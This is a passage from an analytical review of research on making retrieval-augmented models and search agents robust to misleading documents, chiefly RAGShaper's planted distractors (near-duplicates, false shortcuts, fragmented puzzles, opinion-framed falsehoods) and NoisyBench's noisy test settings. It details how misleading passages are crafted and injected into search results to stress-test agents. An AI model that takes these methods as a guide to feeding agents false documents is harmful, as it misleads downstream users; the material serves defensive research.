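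Hard training still helped when an ordinary search found no gold passage. On the Retrieve prompts for Natural Questions, the 8B model answered 16.7% of these cases correctly after Hard training and 10.0% after Retrieve training. But prompts with a gold passage were far more common, and on those it scored 61.1% after Hard training and 66.9% after Retrieve training. The figures for failed searches can also be unreliable because they may rest on few questions. On TriviaQA's Rerank prompts, the reported percentages are consistent with a group of only 36.

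*Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning is ill-suited to teaching a model to filter out noise while still using relevant text. The 8B model's losses with gold passages are consistent with this argument. The paper proposes changing how fine-tuning alters the model's attention.

### Better reading or more use of memory?

Amiraz and colleagues explain that without a gold passage, a correct answer must come from the model's memory. The 800 training questions could not have taught the models many of the facts in the test questions, so training probably made the models more willing to answer from memory when distractors were present.

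Testing the models without documents would show how much they already knew. Amiraz and colleagues did not do this, but Cuconasu and colleagues did, with the same two Llama models. The comparison in the table is loose because they used different samples of questions and had a language model judge the answers, which is more lenient. Scores are percentages.

| Questions | Model | Only hard distractors, untrained | Only hard distractors, Hard training | No documents, untrained |
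|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3B | 19.4 | 26.5 | 58.6 |
| | 8B | 16.4 | 39.0 | 67.4 |
| PopQA | 3B | 12.5 | 21.5 | 20.6 |
| | 8B | 12.5 | 29.9 | 30.6 |
| TriviaQA | 3B | 40.3 | 57.7 | 68.0 |
| | 8B | 42.7 | 72.5 | 80.8 |

After Hard training, the models scored about as well on PopQA as they did with no documents, but worse than that on the other two sets. One would expect this if the distractors had been suppressing answers the models already knew and training had partly restored them.

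Other work suggests that this suppression is common. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment on six language models in which, in over 60% of cases, adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, made the models disregard an answer they knew. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, includes a test without documents, which Amiraz and colleagues do not. Documents without the answer lowered the model's scores by 30–40% compared with no documents, but by only 10% after training on questions with irrelevant documents.

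Training a model to fall back on its memory is useful, but it is safest when limited to questions the model can already answer. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of ways to make models use context properly, first asks each model questions without documents and keeps the ones it answers correctly. It then pairs those questions with irrelevant text and trains the model to repeat its original answers. Amiraz and colleagues did not filter their questions this way, so their training, like RbFT's, sometimes rewarded the model for guessing.

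Their training prompt also left out the option to abstain, although the distracting-effect score treats abstaining as the right response to these passages. They did not measure the score again after training, so the trained models may have become less likely to abstain. Trappolini and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, count an answer as correct only if the prompt contains a relevant passage. By that rule, all gains without a gold passage would count as errors.

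Similar distractors can also teach models to abstain. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024), one of the sources for the four generated types, found that models trained to abstain when given random excerpts often failed to generalise. When training also included unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the reading test, results were near-perfect on texts of varying relevance written by ChatGPT.

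Some evidence suggests that Hard training also improved reading, mainly in the smaller model. PopQA questions cover obscure subjects, so memory is of limited help. On PopQA's Hard prompts that included a gold passage, the 3B model scored 60.4% after Hard training and 53.2% after Retrieve training. Without documents, it could answer only about a fifth of PopQA questions, so at least part of the gain probably came from picking out the right passage. The 8B model improved much less, from 66.5% to 68.3%, and scored slightly higher, 69.0%, after Rerank training.

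## Four kinds of misleading document for search agents: how RAGShaper builds them

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the documents and the model only had to answer. To teach a search agent by imitation how to recover from a bad document, researchers need trajectories in which another agent does so. In *RAGShaper*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces such trajectories automatically, then fine-tuned two models on them.

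RAGShaper does not rely on questions written by people, for three reasons. Annotators can keep only a few documents in mind, so their questions usually need few searches. A document collection may contain no wrong document that closely resembles the right one. And people who write questions and answers seldom record how they recovered from a failed search. To fill these gaps, RAGShaper uses text generated by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model serves both as the curator, which collects facts and writes distractors, and as the teacher, which answers the resulting questions.

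### From a Wikipedia entity to a question

The curator starts from a seed, the name of something in Wikipedia, and has two tools. One searches a document collection by vector similarity and returns only documents that score above 0.8. The other creates distractors and stores them. The curator chooses each action based on the steps that led to it. The steps form a tree, and each node after the seed holds an action, the curator's reason for it and the result.

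Suppose the seed is MathSoft, a software company. The curator might learn from its first search that MathSoft made Mathcad, a calculation program, and from its second that MathSoft sold the Mathcad division. It might then write a false account of the sale before searching for the division's later history. The curator is instructed to build a chain of at least ten facts where possible, each of which enables the next search. At each step, it should also note a detail that an agent could check, such as a date or version number. It must write at least five distractors per seed, starting after its first successful search.

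Each path through the tree runs from the seed to one of the end points. RAGShaper scores a path by counting its documents, both retrieved documents and planted distractors, and keeps the two highest-scoring paths. A path with 40 retrieved documents and six distractors scores 46, whether or not the documents form a coherent chain.

This selection often removes nothing. The tree can split in two only at its first two levels, where each node splits with a probability of 0.5. After that, every branch continues as a single line, up to a depth of 30. The tree therefore has between one and four paths, with an average of 2.25. Five trees in eight have no more than two paths, so RAGShaper keeps everything in them.

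A language model then reads all the steps on a path, including the curator's reasons, and works backwards to write a question. The question can have at most two sentences, must require at least three dependent steps and must have a very short answer. At least one planted document should be able to mislead a careless solver. A ten-step path may therefore yield a question that uses only three of its steps, and some of the path's distractors may be irrelevant to the question.

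### The four types

Tao and colleagues illustrate their four types of distractor with a question about Mathcad. The question describes a software company, founded by two MIT graduates, that sold the division behind its main product to the division's managers. That division had developed a computer algebra system that first ran on DOS, and the question asks in what month the next-generation version officially came out.

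The company is MathSoft. In January 2001, a group of its managers bought the division for $7 million, according to The Seattle Times' *MathSoft relocates headquarters here* (2001). They ran it as a separate company until 2006, when PTC, a larger software company, bought it. PTC later released Mathcad Prime, the new generation. To answer the question, an agent has to identify MathSoft, follow the division through both sales and find the release date of the right product.

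The near-duplicate with wrong metadata, or Doppelgänger, covers the right topic but the wrong year, version or identifier, such as a company's 2025 financial report when the question is about 2024. An agent that goes by general resemblance will copy a figure from the wrong report unless it checks the year first. For the Mathcad question, the curator wrote a "2017 Edition" of the user guide for Mathcad 15.0, with 2017 as the release year. Mathcad 15.0 belongs to the old product line, so an agent can discard the guide by comparing version names, even if it doesn't know that version 15.0 came out in June 2010.

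A false shortcut interferes with a chain of facts in which A leads to B and B leads to C. The distractor leaves out B and either links A directly to C or casts doubt on whether A leads to C. Tao and colleagues give the example of a virus that causes fever, which causes weakness. In the distractor, it "remains unknown" whether the virus causes weakness. An agent that accepts this may stop and answer that nobody knows. It would do better to look up what the virus does, find that it causes fever, and then look up what fever causes.

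In the Mathcad version, PTC acquires Mathcad directly from MathSoft in 2001. The curator has combined the year of the first sale with the buyer in the second and left out the managers. An agent that accepts this might conclude that MathSoft never sold the division to its managers and so cannot be the company in the question. It can correct the mistake by searching for the sale to the managers.

A Fragmented Puzzle splits the answer across several documents, and the agent fails by stopping its search too early. If the question is how many years a company has been profitable, each document might cover a single year. Every document may be accurate, but an agent that reads only one or two will give too low a number. To avoid this, the agent needs to work out what a complete answer requires and keep searching until it has found every part.

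The Mathcad example fits this description only loosely. It is a single overview of the program's history that skips from MathSoft's release of Mathcad in 1986 to a "next major corporate milestone" in 2006, omitting the managers' purchase in 2001. The overview is misleading as well as incomplete, because "next" implies that nothing important happened in between.

An opinion-framed falsehood, or Subjective Fallacy, presents a factual error as part of a review or personal opinion. If a drug is 95% effective, the distractor might be a comment by someone who feels that it is useless despite the claims. An agent would be wrong to give this comment the same weight as other evidence, and should look for a source with direct knowledge. In the Mathcad example, the curator wrote a review of Mathcad Prime 1.0, dated 2010, in the voice of a user who was thrilled when it reached the market. PTC (2011)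 announced the product on January 10, 2011, so a careful agent would trust the announcement over the reviewer's date.

The announcement also casts doubt on RAGShaper's answer to the question, which is November. PTC called Mathcad Prime 1.0 the next generation of its calculation software and said it was available immediately, which suggests a January release. If PTC had released it the previous November, the planted review would have the right year and would not be false, so either the answer or one of the distractors appears to be flawed. The curator's prompt requires at least two independent observations for any detail that decides the answer, but the curator itself has to apply this rule.

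### Can a careful agent reject all four?

RAGShaper's main safeguard is a rule in the curator's prompt that every distractor must be "logically distinguishable" by something such as its year, version or scope. The rule is needed because the agent answering the question cannot know which documents are distractors. In the prompt's bad example, one document gives a company's founding year as 2015 and another gives it as 2016, with no other context, so a reader could only guess which is right. The good example pairs an audited annual report for 2015 with a preliminary draft for 2016. Both can be accurate, but a question about the audited 2015 figures fits only the first.

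Near-duplicates fit this rule best, since an agent can reject them by comparing the document with the question. In one published trajectory, the teacher has to find the publication year of an allegorical epic that the Holy Roman Emperor Maximilian I commissioned for the printing press. Its first search finds two works from his reign, the *Ambraser Heldenbuch*, which a scribe finished in 1516, and *Theuerdank*, published in 1517. The teacher rules out the first because it is a manuscript and answers 1517. The *Ambraser Heldenbuch* is a real book, and an ordinary search could easily have returned an accurate passage about it.

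The other types are harder to judge from the text alone. An accurate page about a company's profit in 2019 may contain no sign that another page covers 2020. An agent answering a question about the total can notice that the 2020 figure is missing, but it has to search again to find it.

False shortcuts are supposed to have hedged wording, which would give the agent a reason for caution, but the one about Mathcad states the 2001 acquisition as plain fact. Next to an accurate page that dates PTC's purchase to 2006, it looks much like the bad example in the prompt. An agent can still reject it, because the question describes a sale to the managers and other sources confirm that sale. Even the planted overview helps, since it puts a corporate milestone in 2006.

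Opinion-framed falsehoods have a similar problem, because a personal tone suggests that a source is less reliable but doesn't show which of its facts are wrong. The curator's prompt specifies a review with one plausible factual error, such as a wrong model number, but real reviewers usually get model numbers right.

An agent may therefore need evidence from outside the document to identify three of the four types of distractor. This is reasonable because the agent, unlike RbFT's models, can search again, and the true documents remain in the collection. But whether it can identify a distractor then depends on what the search returns, which the curator cannot fully control when it writes the distractor.

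The paper doesn't describe a separate check, like PrismRAG's scoring step, that the distractors follow the rule. The model that writes the question also has to explain how the planted documents could mislead and how to see through them. Tao and colleagues keep these explanations so that others can trace how the dataset was built, but they don't describe testing the explanations or using them to reject questions.

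Distractors can also be too easy to spot for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. The genuine documents come from Wikipedia, which does not publish first-person reviews, so a passage in RAGShaper's training data whose writer was "thrilled" by a product launch is almost certainly planted. A model could learn to dismiss anything in the first person, a shortcut like the one BiDAF took with AddSent. On the open web, it would then ignore many accurate reviews and remain just as vulnerable to falsehoods in neutral prose. As with RbFT, the planted documents may also share a recognisable style, since one language model wrote them all.

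### How the teacher meets the distractors

RAGShaper takes its training trajectories from the teacher, which starts with only the question and the search tool and isn't told that some documents are planted. It doesn't use the curator's own steps because they may be noisy or inefficient, and because the curator knows which documents it made up. The teacher's prompt advises it to split a complex question into simpler ones, check that the results match its purpose and reword searches that fail. If several rounds of searching find nothing, the teacher may answer from its own knowledge.

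The software keeps the planted documents in a second collection and mixes them into the teacher's results. With the usual five documents per search, it follows these rules:

- The first search returns three documents from the real collection and two from the planted one.
- If the previous search returned a planted document, the next one returns five real documents.
- In all other cases, there is a 0.5 probability of three real documents and two planted ones. Otherwise, all five are real.

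The first search therefore always includes planted documents and the second never does. The third includes them half the time. For every search after the first, the probability of an injection, p, depends on the probability for the search before it:

p(this search) = 0.5 × (1 − p(previous search))

| Search | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Later searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of planted documents | 100% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 31.3% | about 33% |

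The probability settles at one search in three, where p = 0.5 × (1 − p). Over ten searches, the teacher would see an average of about 7.6 planted documents out of 50, or 15%, which is below the 20% in RbFT's mildest training setting.

These figures assume that enough documents pass the similarity threshold of 0.8. A mixed search returns at most three real and two planted documents, and it returns no planted documents if none is close enough to the query. The distractors the teacher sees also depend on its queries. For example, a search for Mathcad Prime's release date is unlikely to return a false account of MathSoft's sale, so a teacher that takes a different route to the answer may miss the distractors on the curator's path.

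After the teacher reads a planted document, Tao and colleagues keep planted documents out of its next search results to prevent "continuous hallucination loops". This also makes recovery easier than it would be on the real web, where a second search may return the same false claim in different words. A model trained on these trajectories could learn to trust a second search too readily.

Another possible shortcut is for a model to choose the claim that more documents support. This would often work because a full set of mixed results has three real documents and only two planted ones. The shortcut is sensible when the documents are independent, but it fails when many pages repeat the same mistake.

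### The Davyum trajectory

Another published trajectory shows the teacher rejecting a false document. The question asks for the official name of a synthetic element that some people unofficially proposed naming after the chemist Humphry Davy in 2014. Its provisional name was ununpentium, its discovery was recognized in December 2015, and its official name, moscovium, was approved in November 2016.

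In its first reasoning step, before any search, the teacher identifies the element as number 115, recalls the name "Moscovium" and notes that the mention of Davy could be a trick. It then searches for "Moscovium name approved November 2016 official name element 115". Two results confirm that the element received the name on November 28, 2016, in honour of the Moscow region. According to a third, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, which approves element names, chose "Davyum" instead.

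The teacher notices the contradiction and guesses that the false name comes from the unofficial proposal. It then searches for the origin of "Davyum". Under the retrieval rule, the results cannot include planted documents this time. The results attribute "Davyum" to an online campaign and "moscovium" to the element's discoverers. The teacher concludes that the planted document is misinformation and answers "Moscovium".

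Tao and colleagues present this as resilience against a false source. The teacher sensibly compared the documents, looked for an explanation of the conflict and checked that explanation with another search. But the test was easy because the teacher knew the answer and put it in the query, which made supporting pages more likely to appear. The question also calls the Davy proposal unofficial while asking for the official name, which nearly rules out "Davyum" before the search begins. A student model can learn from this example to check a remembered answer against documents, but it learns less about finding an unfamiliar answer when some of the sources are false.

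The document is also an odd example of an opinion-framed falsehood. Apart from the remark that chemists had "finally recognized" Davy's legacy, it reads like a news report, and nobody in it offers a personal view. It is closer to the counterfactual documents in RbFT. If other distractors fit their labels as loosely, a breakdown of the teacher's success by distractor type would be hard to interpret.

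### What enters training

RAGShaper keeps a trajectory only if the teacher's answer has an F1 above 0.9 against the reference answer. Because the answers are short, this filter is almost as strict as exact match. If the reference has four words or fewer, one extra or missing word drops the F1 below 0.9.

The filter removes cases in which a distractor led the teacher to a wrong final answer, but it doesn't check how the teacher reached a right one. The teacher may have answered from memory, or may even have accepted a distractor's false claim along the way. On the Mathcad question, a teacher that accepted the false 2001 acquisition could still look up Mathcad Prime and find the expected month.

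Errors in the reference answers do more harm. If the reference answer is "November" but Mathcad Prime first came out in January, the filter discards every trajectory that ends in "January" and keeps any that end in "November". The student then learns from an agent that reached the wrong answer, perhaps by trusting a bad source.

The filter also leaves no examples of abstention. The prompt lets the teacher report that it cannot find an answer, but every question has a specific reference answer, so that reply would score zero. The student trains on long, successful searches, but never on one where the agent searches properly and then reports that the evidence is missing.

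The student is trained by supervised fine-tuning to predict the tokens that the teacher wrote in the remaining trajectories. As in Search-R1, the retrieved documents stay in the student's context, but their tokens don't count towards the loss. In the Davyum trajectory, the student therefore learns to reproduce the teacher's suspicion of the false report and its decision to search again, but not the report itself.

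Training weights every token of the teacher's reasoning equally, including any mistakes. If the teacher follows a near-duplicate for two searches before it notices the wrong year, the student learns to imitate those searches as well as the correction. The student also gets no labels showing which documents were planted. RAGShaper has no equivalent of RbFT's detection task and relies on the student to learn good habits from the teacher's reasoning.

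Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering. The smaller has 4 billion parameters, and the larger has 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The team trained both models on 4,500 trajectories. They also trained the larger model on a bigger set, whose size the paper gives as 6,000 in one place and 6,500 in others. Each run went through its data five times.

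The questions cover many subjects, and the largest category, artworks, makes up only 18%. Human-written questions mostly take two or three searches, while many of RAGShaper's take more than ten and a few take over 40. Models trained on RAGShaper's trajectories had higher average scores than models trained on the same number of human-written examples, but the two sets differ in length and difficulty as well as in their distractors.

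## What RAGShaper's results show

Tao and colleagues tested their models on four question sets they had not used in training: Bamboogle (multi-step questions), PopQA (obscure subjects), Natural Questions, and AmbigQA (queries from Natural Questions with more than one plausible answer). They took their test settings, including a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for agents to search, from *DecEx-RAG* (Leng, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which is also the strongest earlier method in their comparison. DecEx-RAG trains an agent on individual decisions, such as whether to search again, and scores each option by how often it leads to a correct answer.

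The table gives exact match and F1 as percentages, with the number of training examples in brackets. The last four columns use the larger Qwen3 model.

| Questions | Search-R1 | DecEx-RAG | Human-written data (4,500) | RAGShaper (4,500) | RAGShaper (larger set) | RAGShaper without distractors (4,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 30.4 / 43.2 | 37.6 / 49.3 | 50.4 / 67.5 | 58.5 / 70.3 | 60.0 / 72.6 | 38.4 / 58.9 |
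| PopQA | 41.3 / 46.4 | 51.3 / 53.2 | 35.2 / 48.3 | 37.4 / 47.8 | 38.9 / 49.6 | 27.9 / 42.4 |
| Natural Questions | 36.0 / 45.0 | 36.0 / 47.2 | 31.5 / 47.4 | 38.3 / 50.0 | 41.3 / 54.8 | 28.0 / 44.2 |
| AmbigQA | 49.2 / 60.4 | 49.5 / 59.5 | 52.1 / 69.0 | 61.3 / 71.4 | 61.1 / 71.1 | 41.0 / 61.2 |
| Average | 39.2 / 48.8 | 43.6 / 52.3 | 42.3 / 58.0 | 48.8 / 59.8 | 50.3 / 62.0 | 33.8 / 51.6 |

### Earlier methods used a weaker model

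RAGShaper's lead over the earlier methods is weak evidence for the quality of its training data, because its scores come from a different and larger model, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. Most of the scores for earlier methods are identical to those published by Leng and colleagues, who trained the older Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 questions and limited every agent to three documents per search and four rounds. RAGShaper's agents were probably allowed more rounds, since their test prompt includes advice on what to do after more than five failed searches.

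In their appendix, Tao and colleagues describe Search-R1 as using DeepSeek-R1 and another baseline, Search-o1, as using OpenAI's o1-preview. Both models are much stronger than Qwen2.5 7B, but the reported scores don't seem to come from them. Leng and colleagues had retrained Search-R1 on their own small training set, and they attribute Search-o1's modest score to complex prompts that work poorly with smaller models.

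Even with a stronger model, RAGShaper did badly on PopQA. Its exact match was 37.4% with 4,500 examples and 38.9% with the larger set, compared with 51.3% for DecEx-RAG. Eight earlier methods in Tao and colleagues' table scored higher than 38.9%, although they mark it as the second-best score. They left out an untrained model that searches once and then answers, which also did better, scoring 40.8% in tests by Leng and colleagues.

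The synthetic data is probably not the cause, because the Qwen3 model trained on human-written questions scored even lower, at 35.2%. Answer wording may explain part of the gap, since DecEx-RAG's lead over RAGShaper's 4,500-example model shrinks from 13.9 points on exact match to 5.4 on F1. The test prompt may matter too. It includes an instruction to admit when the collection lacks the information. Such an admission scores zero, whereas DecEx-RAG's agent may answer from memory.

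### The comparison with human-written questions

A fairer test of the data is to compare RAGShaper with the same Qwen3 model trained on 4,500 examples from HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA. On average, RAGShaper scored 6.5 points higher on exact match but only 1.8 points higher on F1, and its F1 on PopQA was slightly lower. The two scores can diverge when one model gives terser answers. RAGShaper's questions all have very short answers, so its models were trained to leave out extra words.

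Wording may also explain another pair of results. After training on the human-written questions, the 30B model had a lower exact match score than the 4B model on Natural Questions (31.5% against 33.5%) and AmbigQA (52.1% against 52.9%), but a higher F1 on both. The larger model seems to have come closer to the right answers more often, even though it matched their exact wording less often.

With the 4B model, RAGShaper's data raised average exact match from 38.5% to 44.0% and F1 from 52.4% to 54.9%. On Natural Questions, however, the model trained on human-written questions did better on both scores, although Tao and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. More than half of the average gain in exact match came from Bamboogle, where RAGShaper led by 13.6 points. Bamboogle counts for a quarter of the average but has only about 120 questions, so a score near 50% on it has a standard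 error of about 4.6 points.

Tao and colleagues also don't explain how the human-written examples became training trajectories. HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA supply questions and answers but no records of an agent searching, so a person or a model must have produced the searches. If it was a weaker teacher than RAGShaper's, some of RAGShaper's advantage would come from its teacher.

The most useful comparison missing from RAGShaper is with the untrained Qwen3 model, using the same search tool and prompt. Without it, we can't tell whether training on RAGShaper's data improved the model or only harmed it less than the alternatives did. Harm is a real possibility, because in *ACC* (2026), a study of training on agents' records, fine-tuning on raw search trajectories made a model worse on tests with long texts. *ACC*'s training loss, like RAGShaper's, covered only what the agent wrote, not what it retrieved.

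The scores may also be slightly too high. Tao and colleagues kept the best-performing saved version of each model, but they don't mention using a separate set of questions to choose it. If they used the test scores, the chosen version's score was probably partly due to luck.

### Training without distractors

To measure what the distractors contributed, Tao and colleagues built another training set of 4,500 examples. This time the curator could not write distractors, so the teacher saw only real documents. Average exact match fell from 48.8% to 33.8%, and F1 from 59.8% to 51.6%. They conclude that distractors are essential for teaching an agent to tell evidence from noise.

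The RAGShaper paper also notes that exact match fell most on AmbigQA and Bamboogle, by about 20 points each, and calls these sets sensitive to noise. But the model trained with distractors scored much higher on those two sets than on the others. As a share of that model's score, the drops were similar across all four sets, ranging from 25% on PopQA to 34% on Bamboogle.

A 15-point drop is large, and distractors may well explain much of it. The difficulty is that removing them changed several other things:

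- **The documents.** The teacher no longer read any false or misleading text, so the student had no examples of rejecting it.
- **The search results.** Planted documents no longer pushed real ones out of the results, so the teacher had less reason to search again.
- **The questions.** The questions no longer had to leave room for a planted document to mislead a careless solver, so the model writing them was free to write easier ones.
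- **The choice of path.** With no planted documents to count, RAGShaper may have picked different paths and so based its questions on different facts.

Easier questions could account for a good part of the loss. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) also describes synthetic training questions for search agents. As the researchers removed features that prevented shortcuts, such as the choice of obscure subjects, accuracy on the questions rose from 64.2% to 92.0%. Agents trained on two of the easier versions did worse on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, scoring 58.1% and 54.9% instead of 61.9%. Tao and colleagues don't report how hard their questions were without distractors, or how many searches the teacher needed.

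The model trained without distractors also did worse than the one trained on human-written questions, by 8.5 points on exact match and 6.4 on F1. Its average was even slightly lower than that of the 4B model trained on human-written questions. The paper doesn't describe planting any documents in HotpotQA or 2WikiMQA for this comparison, so a model can evidently reach 42.3% without RAGShaper's distractors. Perhaps the rest of RAGShaper's procedure produces poor questions unless distractors make them harder. In that case, the 15-point drop overstates what distractors would add to a good training set.

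Answer wording may also play a part here. A model's F1 minus its exact match is the credit it earned from answers that only partly matched the reference. That was 11.0 points for the model trained with distractors and 17.8 for the one trained without them, so the second model gave more partial matches, or closer ones. Some may have been correct answers with an extra word, and others may have been wrong answers that shared a word with the reference. Both training sets presumably had short answers and passed the same filter, so there is no obvious reason for one model to be wordier. Extra words also lower F1, so measuring how many correct answers were really lost would require a judge that ignores wording.

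### What the tests leave out

None of the four tests includes RAGShaper's planted documents. This is partly a strength, because ordinary Wikipedia results contain a new type of noise, and a gain there cannot come from recognising the curator's style. Such results often include distractors. Cuconasu and colleagues, for example, found a highly distracting passage among the top ten for most queries. But Tao and colleagues did not record which questions came with misleading results, so they cannot show that their model improved on those questions.

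RAGShaper treats AmbigQA as direct evidence that distractor training works, but AmbigQA is difficult because its questions are ambiguous, and the documents may all be accurate and relevant. A question about when a film came out, for example, could mean its premiere or its general release. An agent that finds both dates has to decide which one the user wants, or give both, but it has no false claim to reject. Exact match also accepts any one of the listed answers, which makes it easier to score well. This may be why every model in the table scored much higher on AmbigQA than on Natural Questions, the dataset AmbigQA takes its questions from.

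A direct test would have been fairly easy to run. *HyperEyes* (2026), a study of search agents that also handle images, added between one and ten misleading snippets to the results of an agent's last search and measured the loss of accuracy. It found the snippets by having a language model write misleading variations of the agent's query and running them through a web search service. RAGShaper already had thousands of planted documents sorted by type, and could have held some back and added them to the test searches, one type at a time.

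The researchers also could have tested on the live web, where pages disagree, change and copy one another. A 2018 copy of Wikipedia contains few reviews or outdated manuals, the kinds of page that several of the distractors imitate. The one published trajectory from a trained model doesn't fill this gap. In it, the agent searches several times to work out which Filipino statesman set up a government-in-exile and which city he was mayor of, but by the researchers' description it doesn't have to reject a misleading document.

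### The figures for each type

Tao and colleagues do give figures by type, but these describe the teacher's trajectories rather than the trained models. A language model sorted the trajectories by the teacher's behavior. In 66.9% of them, the teacher identified and dealt with the planted distractors, and in another 4.2% it found nothing useful and answered correctly from memory. It never answered without searching. Tao and colleagues take this as proof that the teacher relied on evidence, but its prompt required it to search, and in the Davyum example it named the element before its first search.

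RAGShaper reports what it calls success rates of 60.6% for fragmented answers, 18.5% for false shortcuts and 1.3% for opinion-framed falsehoods. It concludes that the last two types leave plenty of room for improvement, perhaps through reinforcement learning. The discussion gives no figure for near-duplicates.

The three numbers look more like shares of a whole than success rates. They add up to 80.4%, which would leave a plausible 19.6% for near-duplicates. As success rates, they are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 66.9%, because all three are lower. If these three types were equally common, their average success rate would be 26.8%. Near-duplicates would then have to make up about 55% of all cases to reach that overall rate, even if the teacher handled every one of them successfully. That is possible, but Tao and colleagues mention no such imbalance.

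Success rates this low also conflict with the filter, which kept only trajectories with a correct final answer. The teacher cannot have failed on 98.7% of the opinion-framed falsehoods in the filtered set unless "success" means something narrower than a correct final answer, such as explicitly calling the document unreliable. The rates could instead describe the trajectories before filtering, but the paper does not specify which.

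Either way, the student was probably trained on very few good examples of rejecting an opinion-framed falsehood. If 1.3% is a share of the 4,500 training trajectories, only about 60 contained such a falsehood. If it is a success rate before filtering, the filter removed nearly all the trajectories that contained one. The ablation therefore provides almost no evidence about opinion-framed falsehoods, and any benefit from the distractors came mostly from the other types.

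### An experiment that would isolate each type

Tao and colleagues posted the paper on January 13, 2026, and its public record from that month shows one version and no link to code or data. There appears to be no later version, no replication, and no later study that uses RAGShaper as a baseline. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) cites the paper. Anyone who wants to separate the four types would probably have to rebuild the training set from the published prompts.

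The experiment should start with one fixed set of questions, so that removing a distractor can't make a question easier. The same teacher would answer all of them under six conditions. One would include all four types of distractor in equal numbers. Four would each replace a different type with accurate passages of similar length, and the last would replace all the distractors. For the Mathcad question, the condition without false shortcuts would replace the claim that PTC bought Mathcad from MathSoft in 2001 with, say, a true passage about MathSoft's founders. The researchers would keep only the questions that the teacher answered correctly in every condition, so that each student trained on the same questions and answers.

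RAGShaper's ablation removed everything at once. *FORT-Searcher* is a useful precedent for testing features individually. It removed features one after another, but because this shows only their joint effect, it also removed three of them separately.

The distractors would need checking before training. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) labels each synthetic distractor with its type, the evidence it interferes with and the detail that lets a solver reject it. The researchers discard any distractor that a solver could reject only by knowing the annotators' private notes. They would also discard a blog post about a tournament's ticket sales if the question were about another aspect of the event, because the post wouldn't interfere with the evidence. The same rules would have excluded a Mathcad review whose date may be right.

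Each student and the untrained model would then take a separate test for each of the four types, using planted documents from a different writer, as well as tests on ordinary search results and live web pages. More than one test is necessary because distractors can help on one and hurt on another. In *ACC*, removing them from the search data lowered the score on one long-text test by 3.3 points and raised it by 13.7 points on another, which involved following links in a graph.

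If leaving false shortcuts out of training lowered the score only on the false-shortcut test, the student would have learned a habit specific to false shortcuts. If it lowered all the scores about equally, the student would have learned something more general, such as checking a claim before accepting it. If a student trained only on accurate passages did just as well on every test, RAGShaper's advantage would have come from its questions.

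## Reinforcement learning with noisy documents: NoisyInstruct and ZeroSearch

RAGShaper's models learned by copying a teacher's searches, a form of supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts to work through noisy documents. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues), published on January 13, 2026, the same day as RAGShaper, compared the two methods on the same noisy training set. Supervised fine-tuning usually made the models worse, while reinforcement learning usually made them better.

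### NoisyBench: old tests with noise added

Lee and colleagues built their benchmark, NoisyBench, from eleven existing tests. Three involve retrieved documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue), and three involve reasoning in mathematics, logic and science. Another three, which they call alignment tests, cover social bias, self-awareness and the wish to survive. The last two simulate customer service with software tools. Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four settings:

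- clean, with no distractor
- with 100 random documents
- with 20 random chatbot conversations
- with hard negatives

The retrieval tests already included hard negatives. For the reasoning and alignment tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new ones from a prompt for a long document on the question's topic that would not change the correct answer. A second round of prompts removed distractors that altered the question or gave away the answer.

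All seven models that Lee and colleagues tested had lower average scores in every noisy setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random conversations and 48.0 with hard negatives. With hard negatives, its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. Random documents did more harm than they did in Mazuryk and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because there were 100 of them instead of 14.

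More reasoning did not help. When the researchers generated five answers to each question with hard negatives present, the longer answers were less accurate. Turning the models into agents, with tools such as a retriever and a calculator, raised scores on clean questions but lowered them on noisy ones. Lee and colleagues think the scores fell because agents accept whatever a tool returns and build later steps on it. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context Interference for Reliable and Efficient Search Agents*, traced most of the interference in search agents to the latest retrieved documents. They added a component that cleans up the agent's context, and including it in reinforcement learning made agents more reliable.

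### NoisyInstruct and the reward for citing

The training set, NoisyInstruct, starts from questions and answers that NVIDIA collected to train its Nemotron Nano 2 models. The questions cover mathematics, coding, science, conversation, safety and several languages. Lee and colleagues added hints and the same three kinds of distractors as in NoisyBench. A hint is an encyclopedia-style passage that helps with the question without stating the answer. For a question about the area of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13, for example, a hint might explain how to recognise a right angle from the lengths of the sides. A hard negative distractor might describe how surveyors used to divide triangular fields.

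The training examples come in four combinations, and the target is the correct answer in all of them:

- the question alone
- the question and a hint
- the question and a distractor
- the question, a distractor and a hint

The hint serves as the gold document. Without it, the model has to answer unaided, as it did in RbFT's prompts with five false documents. Training without the hint is less likely to teach the model to guess than those prompts were, because the model can work out the area of a triangle by itself.

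The researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for reinforcement learning. The model attempted each question three times, and GRPO compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. Training then made attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The outcome reward depended on whether the attempt used the correct format and whether a judge model accepted the final answer.

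A model that ignores the hint and remembers the answer earns the same outcome reward as one that uses the hint, so Lee and colleagues added a Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). To earn it, the model must copy or paraphrase useful information from its context and place it between two markers in its reasoning. The judge compares that text with the hint and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A model that finds the correct area earns both rewards if it quotes the rule about right angles, but only the outcome reward if it quotes the surveyors. The paper does not explain how RARE treats examples that have no hint.

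The table gives average scores on NoisyBench with hard negatives. "Prompting" means instructing the untrained model to find the relevant material before it answers.

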